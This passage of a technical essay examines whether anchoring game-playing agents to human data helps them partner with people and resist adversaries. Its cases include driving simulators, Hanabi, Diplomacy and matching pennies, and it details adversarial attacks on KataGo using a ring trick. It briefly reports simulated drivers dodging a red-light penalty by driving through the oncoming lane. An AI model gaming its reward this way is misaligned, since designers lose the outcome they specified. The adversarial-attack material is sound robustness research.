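The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no reward for stopping at an empty junction. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, there was no vehicle to yield to. In another 24%, the agent yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created danger. Self-play can discover yielding to an approaching car because it prevents a crash, but a full stop at an empty junction gains nothing in the simulator, so the agent can learn it only from a rule or an example.

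Written rules can also have loopholes. The penalty for running a red light applied to a line across the agent's own lane, and some agents avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Human drivers would almost never do this, so a human anchor would discourage it even without a rule against it.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Other methods change the training partners instead of the reward. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play relabels them differently for each player during training. A private code such as "red means discard your first card" then stops working, and the agent has to rely on hints that mean the same after relabelling, such as one that identifies a playable card.

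In another approach, which Hu and colleagues outline, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a varied set of partners and then trained a single agent to play well with all of them. The agent can't depend on one partner's habits, but this should help it play with people only if some of its training partners behave enough like them. Gigaflow's training may have had a similar effect. Sisask and colleagues, who followed Gigaflow's design, gave simulated drivers different reward weights, so some avoided collisions at all costs while others largely ignored them.

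The results with the board game club show that an agent can become a much better partner for humans without human data. Hanabi's rules help, because a colour hint must truthfully identify every card of that colour in the partner's hand, so even a partner who knows no conventions learns something from the hint.

### Why words are harder than roads

Physics limits which driving conventions are possible, since two cars cannot occupy the same space and a fast car takes time to stop. Lane markings, signs and maps limit them further. A designer can write down many of the remaining conventions, and agents in self-play can learn much of the rest by avoiding crashes.

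Words have no such constraints, so the game with the cup, key and ball has six equally good codes. Applying Other-Play's shuffle to the words would not help. If the words change places at random between speaker and listener, no code does better than guessing, and the agent learns to ignore what its partner says.

Training with speakers of all six codes would be more useful. The agent could start by guessing and work out its partner's code by seeing which guesses succeed. But it would be learning from human data during the game instead of beforehand, and a large vocabulary would be too much to learn that way.

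The case for human data is therefore much stronger for language than for driving. GPT-3.5 learned to bargain with people through self-play without human games, but it had already learned English from human text.

### Whose conventions the data records

Human data describes the people who produced it at a particular time. All the Hanabi training games came from one website, and their average score was 15.9. Hu and colleagues note that experts tend to play elsewhere, which may be why their agents did worse than human experts when paired with expert volunteers.

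The driving data has a similar limitation. Both studies by Cornelisse and her colleagues took demonstrations only from the autonomous vehicle carrying the sensors, because its path was recorded more accurately than those of the cars around it. Its driving may not be typical of most motorists. The data also contained errors. In the 2024 study, cars replaying the recorded actions left the road more than 12% of the time, while agents trained with the penalty left it only 2–4% of the time when they played among copies. Training on reward can correct errors like these because they lower the reward, but it can't correct a convention learned from the wrong group if that convention works just as well in self-play.

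Anchoring an agent to data from the wrong group of people can be worse than using no human data. Suppose a driving simulator's map doesn't specify which side of the road to use. Agents trained there through self-play without human data would settle on the left about half the time, whereas agents anchored to American drivers would almost always choose the right and crash in Britain. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that adapts agents to a new city through self-play on a map of that city. This can teach an agent the local roads, but a map doesn't record how closely local drivers follow one another or when they let others merge.

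Combining data from several groups creates another problem. If 70% of partners follow one convention and 30% another, an agent that can't tell them apart does best by always following the first. It then fails with the other 30%, which a single average would hide. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the anchor to each partner over repeated games, but they have not tested this.

Conventions also change. Advanced Hanabi players often discuss their games afterwards and refine their methods, so an anchor trained on old games will gradually become outdated. People may also adapt to the agent. Experts averaged 16.9 points in single games with the ordinary best response and 21.2 in repeated games with it, but these were separate experiments, and in the second one the experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned money for each point.

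A fair test of whether human data is necessary would pair people with agents trained with and without it, keeping the rules, training time and amount of computing the same. Some of those people should come from a group that contributed no data, and the researchers should report that group's results separately.

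## Does the anchor protect against adversaries?

Most of the tests with people in Diplomacy, Hanabi and negotiation used ordinary counterparts. One can argue in four steps that a human anchor also helps against adversaries:

1. Self-play leaves an agent with serious errors in situations that it never visits in training.
2. An adversary can lead the agent into those situations.
3. Records of human play cover them.
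4. Playing as people do is sound there.

If all four are true, an agent that stays close to human play gives an adversary less to exploit. The best evidence about blind spots in self-play comes from Go, a two-player zero-sum game where self-play should work well.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and far surpasses the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million.

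The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo with a single trick. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

Self-play tends to remove exploits that are easy to find, because a copy of the program would use them. This one apparently survived because KataGo had little practice with such rings. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo used only 32 steps of search.

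The protection did not last once Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. They trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, and they separately trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant points on the board.

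| Program attacked | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of practice positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, retrained | Nine rounds against new attackers | 4,096 | 59% |
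| New program | Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so their rising win rates from 2023 to 2024 do not mean that practice made KataGo worse. The defences did make attacks require more computing. One new attacker beat the retrained KataGo in 81% of games at 512 search steps but in only 4% at 4,096. The transformer's attacker had used more than four times as much computing in total as the transformer had, which makes that result less striking too.

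Every attacker in the table used some version of the ring. KataGo had trained on many rings by then, but it still misjudged new ones that look much the same to a person. A lack of training examples therefore explains only part of the weakness. The network also fails to generalise from the examples it has, and a network trained on human games could fail in the same way.

There is good evidence that adversaries can bring about the situations they need, even without a trained program or access to the network. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Steering the game is probably harder in Diplomacy, because an adversary controls only one of seven players, though it can also recruit allies.

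The Go results show that an agent trained by self-play without an anchor can be highly exploitable. Nobody in these experiments attacked an anchored version of KataGo, so the results don't show whether an anchor would have helped.

### Would human games have covered the blind spot?

According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against the ring trick virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. They call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a substantially better result by taking over at some point in the game. None of the defended programs meets this standard. These findings are the most encouraging evidence for a human anchor, since playing like a person would have been sound in exactly the positions where KataGo failed.

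But an anchor is a network that predicts people's moves, and it may predict them poorly in unusual positions. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between highly ranked players on the Go server Tygem, without any self-play. They had both networks play against the original attacker from 24 openings containing a ring, 30 times each.

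One was a convolutional network, the usual type in Go programs, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. It lost to the attack in 70% of games. The other network also had transformer layers and lost in 24%. Both had learned from the same human games, so the difference came from their design, and human data alone did not remove the vulnerability.

The likely reason is that strong players seldom build such rings against each other. An amateur who has never seen one can still work out that the inner group is easy to capture, whereas an imitation network has to extrapolate from the games it has seen. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause of KataGo's weakness, because changing the type of network did not fix it. But self-play can't be the whole explanation if a network that never played itself has a similar weakness.

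The rings were already in place when the experiment began, so it does not show that the attacker could have lured these networks into forming them. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and one trained against these networks might have done better. Most importantly, there was no self-play network of the same size and design for comparison, so human data may have reduced the weakness without removing it.

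A larger collection of human games would cover more positions, but only ones that arise when both sides play like people. An adversary can play unlike anyone in the data and look for a position the collection misses. More data can still help if it makes such positions rarer and harder to find.

### When an anchor would correct a mistake

An anchor could correct a mistake like KataGo's under the right conditions. Suppose a program estimates that a quiet move wins 99% of the time and that capturing the inner group wins 98%, but only the capture actually wins. The table shows how often a program with a KL penalty would choose the capture.

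| How often the anchor captures | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2% | under 0.01% |

When a program wrongly evaluates a position as winning, it rates many moves almost equally. Even a fairly weak penalty is then enough to tip the choice toward the move humans would usually play. This is an argument for an anchor, but only if the imitation network favours the right move. If the network shares the blind spot, as in the second row, the penalty hardly helps, and it would discourage the capture even if deeper search began to favour it.

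Cohen, Hutter and colleagues raise a related problem in a 2024 paper, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They consider an idealised imitator that weighs many hypotheses about how a person behaves. The data has ruled out most of them for familiar situations, but in an unprecedented situation, hypotheses that fitted the past equally well predict different actions. The imitator therefore has to give some probability to many actions that the person would never take, and a KL penalty does little to prevent them.

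For example, suppose people would almost never make a certain blunder. If the imitator has learned this and gives the blunder a probability of one in a million, an agent that always makes it is 13.8 nats from the anchor. At Cicero's λ of 0.003, the penalty is 0.041 points on a scale where the average player scores 0.143. If the position is new and the imitator gives the blunder a probability of 5%, the distance is only 3.0 nats and the penalty is 0.009 points. An adversary who leads an agent into unfamiliar positions therefore also reduces the penalty for blundering.

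Cohen and colleagues study agents that pursue reward in ways their designers would reject, not agents that face a hostile opponent. They also say present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it. Real imitation networks may instead be overconfident in new positions, in which case the penalty would be strong but might hold the agent to the wrong move.

### Predictable habits in matching pennies

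Staying close to even a perfect model of human play can make an agent exploitable, because people have habits that an opponent can use against them. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point if the choices are the same and loses a point if they differ. The value of the game is zero, and each player can guarantee it by choosing heads with probability one half.

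Suppose people choose heads 70% of the time, and both players are agents anchored to that habit. If p is the matcher's probability of heads and q is the other player's, the equilibrium of the penalised game satisfies

ln( p/(1−p) ) = ln(0.7/0.3) + 2(2q−1)/λ,

ln( q/(1−q) ) = ln(0.7/0.3) − 2(2p−1)/λ.

In each equation, the first term on the right comes from the anchor and the second from the reward. An adversary who knows p always chooses the side the matcher chooses less often, so the matcher's exploitability is 2p − 1 when p is at least one half. Against a person who picks heads 70% of the time, the matcher gains 0.4 · (2p − 1) points per round.

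| Anchor strength λ | Matcher chooses heads | Exploitability | Gain against a 70%-heads human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.3% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 73.7% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Infinite (imitation) | 70.0% | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The anchor makes the matcher lean towards heads, which helps it against an ordinary person but makes it easier for an adversary to exploit. In this game, every 0.01 points the matcher gains against the human adds 0.025 points of exploitability.

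At λ = 1 and λ = 2, the matcher is more exploitable than one that only imitates people. At λ = 2, it expects the other player to choose heads 59% of the time, because that player is also anchored. This expectation and the matcher's own anchor both push it toward heads.

People have habits like these in larger games too. For example, they usually keep to an agreement about leaving Paris, so a message about an invented agreement could mislead Cicero's imitation policy.

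### What piKL's second theorem promises

Jacob and colleagues do prove a result about exploitability. Their second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players use piKL. It defines

β = max ln( 1/τ(a) ),

where the maximum runs over all the player's actions. β is therefore large if the anchor gives some action a very small probability. The theorem states that once the players' average policies have settled, neither player can gain more than λβ in the original game by switching to another policy.

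The proof starts from the fact that the average policies settle at an equilibrium of the penalised game, where no switch improves a player's reward minus its penalty. Any switch that raises the reward must therefore raise the penalty by at least as much. The maximum penalty is λβ, for always taking the action least likely under the anchor.

When both players have the same λ and β, an agent's exploitability, measured from the value of the game, can be up to twice this limit. The agent may already be earning up to λβ less than the value before its opponent switches, and the opponent can then gain up to another λβ.

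In matching pennies, β is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. At λ = 0.1, exploitability is therefore at most 0.24, and it is actually 0.05. At λ = 1, the limit is 2.4, which is uninformative because nobody can lose more than one point per round. In games with many actions, β can be much larger. If the anchor gives one action a probability of one in a million, β is 13.8. If the anchor rules out an action, β is infinite and the theorem guarantees no protection.

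The theorem limits how much harm an anchor can do to an agent that would otherwise reach an equilibrium. It does not show that an anchor protects the agent. The limit is lowest at λ = 0, where there is no anchor, and it rises with λ. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide coins among several fields and the higher bid wins each field. With 10 coins and 3 fields, raising λ brought the policy closer to its anchor and made it more exploitable. The anchor chose among all actions with equal probability, so the example does not involve human play.

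Matching pennies and Blotto are small enough for an algorithm to solve, so an unanchored agent has no errors for human data to correct. In Go or Diplomacy, self-play may end far from an equilibrium. An anchor could then lower exploitability if it corrected more errors than it added, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does.

### Expecting others to be human

Diplodocus and Cicero use a stronger anchor for predicting others than for choosing their own moves. This can increase both an agent's gains against humans and its losses to an adversary. Suppose a matcher predicts its opponent at λ = 2, and therefore expects heads 59% of the time, but has no penalty on its own choice, so it always picks heads. It gains 0.4 points per round from the 70%-heads human, more than any agent in the table, but an adversary who always picks tails beats it every time.

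Diplodocus is less extreme, because the population it plans for also includes players who mostly pursue their own score. Bakhtin and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies found by their algorithm approach an equilibrium in which no player knows another's anchor strength. This gives weaker protection than an ordinary equilibrium, because an opponent who learns the agent's real anchor strength can respond to its actual policy instead of the population's average.

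### Protection designed for an unknown opponent

Some methods use a model of the opponent but limit the agent's losses if the model is wrong. One is restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). The agent assumes that its opponent follows a fixed model with probability w and is otherwise free to play anything, then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. At w = 1 it plays a best response to the model, and at w = 0 it plays an equilibrium of the original game.

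When we apply the method to the matcher, using people's habit of choosing heads 70% of the time as the model, each unit of lean towards heads gains 0.4 points if the model is right and loses a whole point if the opponent is an adversary. If w is the probability that the model is right, leaning raises the expected score only when 0.4w is greater than 1 − w, which means w has to exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, the matcher chooses heads half the time and nobody can exploit it.

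Better compromises exist in richer games. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, Johanson and colleagues found strategies that exploited the opponent's suspected habits but were much more robust than ordinary best responses.

Restricted Nash response uses data to predict how the opponent will play but, crucially, also allows for an opponent who doesn't play as predicted. The agent may play in whatever way handles both. An anchor, by contrast, is a KL penalty on the agent's own moves and has no setting for how likely an adversary is. DiL-piKL comes closer to restricted Nash response because some of its simulated players are almost free of the anchor, but they respond to a population rather than to the agent's real policy. Restricted Nash response doesn't carry over directly to Diplomacy, however, because its guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games.

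Another result might seem to rescue the KL penalty. In *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary*, published in 2022, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues show that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to preparing for an imaginary opponent who changes the rewards. After seeing the agent's policy, this opponent subtracts an amount c(a) from the reward of each action a, subject to the condition

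Σ τ(a) · exp( c(a)/λ ) ≤ 1.

For every change that meets this condition, the agent's expected reward is at least its original expected reward minus the penalty. This guarantee is useful when the reward function may be slightly wrong.

A real opponent doesn't have to respect the condition. In matching pennies, an opponent who chooses tails more often than the matcher expected lowers the matcher's reward for heads by some amount x and raises its reward for tails by the same amount. The condition becomes

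0.7 · exp(x/λ) + 0.3 · exp(−x/λ) ≤ 1,

which is false for every positive x, whatever the anchor strength. So the guarantee excludes even a slight shift towards tails, the very change an adversary would make. It does cover small shifts towards heads, but those help a matcher that leans towards heads. Robustness to certain changes in reward is therefore a different property from robustness to an opponent who chooses how to play.

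### What the Diplomacy experiments measured

To test the anchor directly, researchers could take two versions of one agent that differ only in anchor strength, freeze both, and train a separate adversary against each with the same amount of computing. Each version needs its own adversary because the Go results show that an agent that resists an old attack can still be vulnerable to new ones. If the anchor protects the agent, the adversary should win less often against the more strongly anchored version or need more training to beat it.

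None of the papers on piKL, Diplodocus or Cicero reports training an adversary against an anchored agent. Jacob and colleagues played their agents against fixed programs, including imitation policies and earlier search agents. They note that putting one agent among six copies of another shows whether the newcomer can "invade" that population. A successful invasion reveals a weakness, but a failed one is weak evidence of safety because a fixed program does not search for weaknesses. The adversary that beat the two-player version of DORA doesn't show whether an anchor would have helped, because DORA had no anchor and nobody trained an adversary against an anchored counterpart.

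Anthony, Eccles and colleagues came closer in their 2020 paper *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, which estimated the exploitability of an imitation policy and of policies trained further through self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the training as fictitious play, in which agents respond to one another's past policies, with a modification meant to reduce drift from human conventions. The resulting policy was stronger than pure imitation, both when one copy played six imitators and when six copies played one imitator.

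This comparison can't isolate an anchor's effect, because the trained policies differed from the imitation policy in strength as well as in distance from human play. Either could account for a difference in exploitability. Any estimate of exploitability is also only a lower bound, because a better search might find a worse weakness.

Cicero's simulations give limited evidence about the opposite extreme, pure imitation. Extra messages influenced imitation agents much more than Cicero, whose planning lets it depart from human habits. The policy closer to human behaviour was more exploitable in this one way, though Cicero differed from the imitation agents in more than anchor strength.

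### What anonymous opponents could not try

In Diplodocus's tournament and Cicero's league games, people didn't know which player was the program. They therefore couldn't knowingly follow one agent from game to game, repeat a trick that had worked on it, or learn how readily it breaks an alliance, all of which an adversary would do.

The last of these matters most for an agent like Diplodocus, which plans as if others don't know how weakly it is anchored. A player who had faced it twenty times under its own name might work out how weak the anchor is. One of the experts who reviewed its games called its reasons for changing alliances predictable.

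Cicero won most of its 24 later games. These were closer to a hostile test because the players knew they would face a program, but the researchers had recruited them for a study of persuasion and deception, not to find exploits.

Telling the six human players which player is the agent would let them agree to attack it, and even a perfect player might lose to all six at once. Researchers could measure this effect by naming a human expert in other games and seeing how much the expert's score falls. A larger fall for the agent would suggest a weakness specific to the agent.

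A serious flaw can go unnoticed through years of public play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring trick until the attacker they trained found it in 2022. By comparison, each version of Diplodocus played only 50 games with people.
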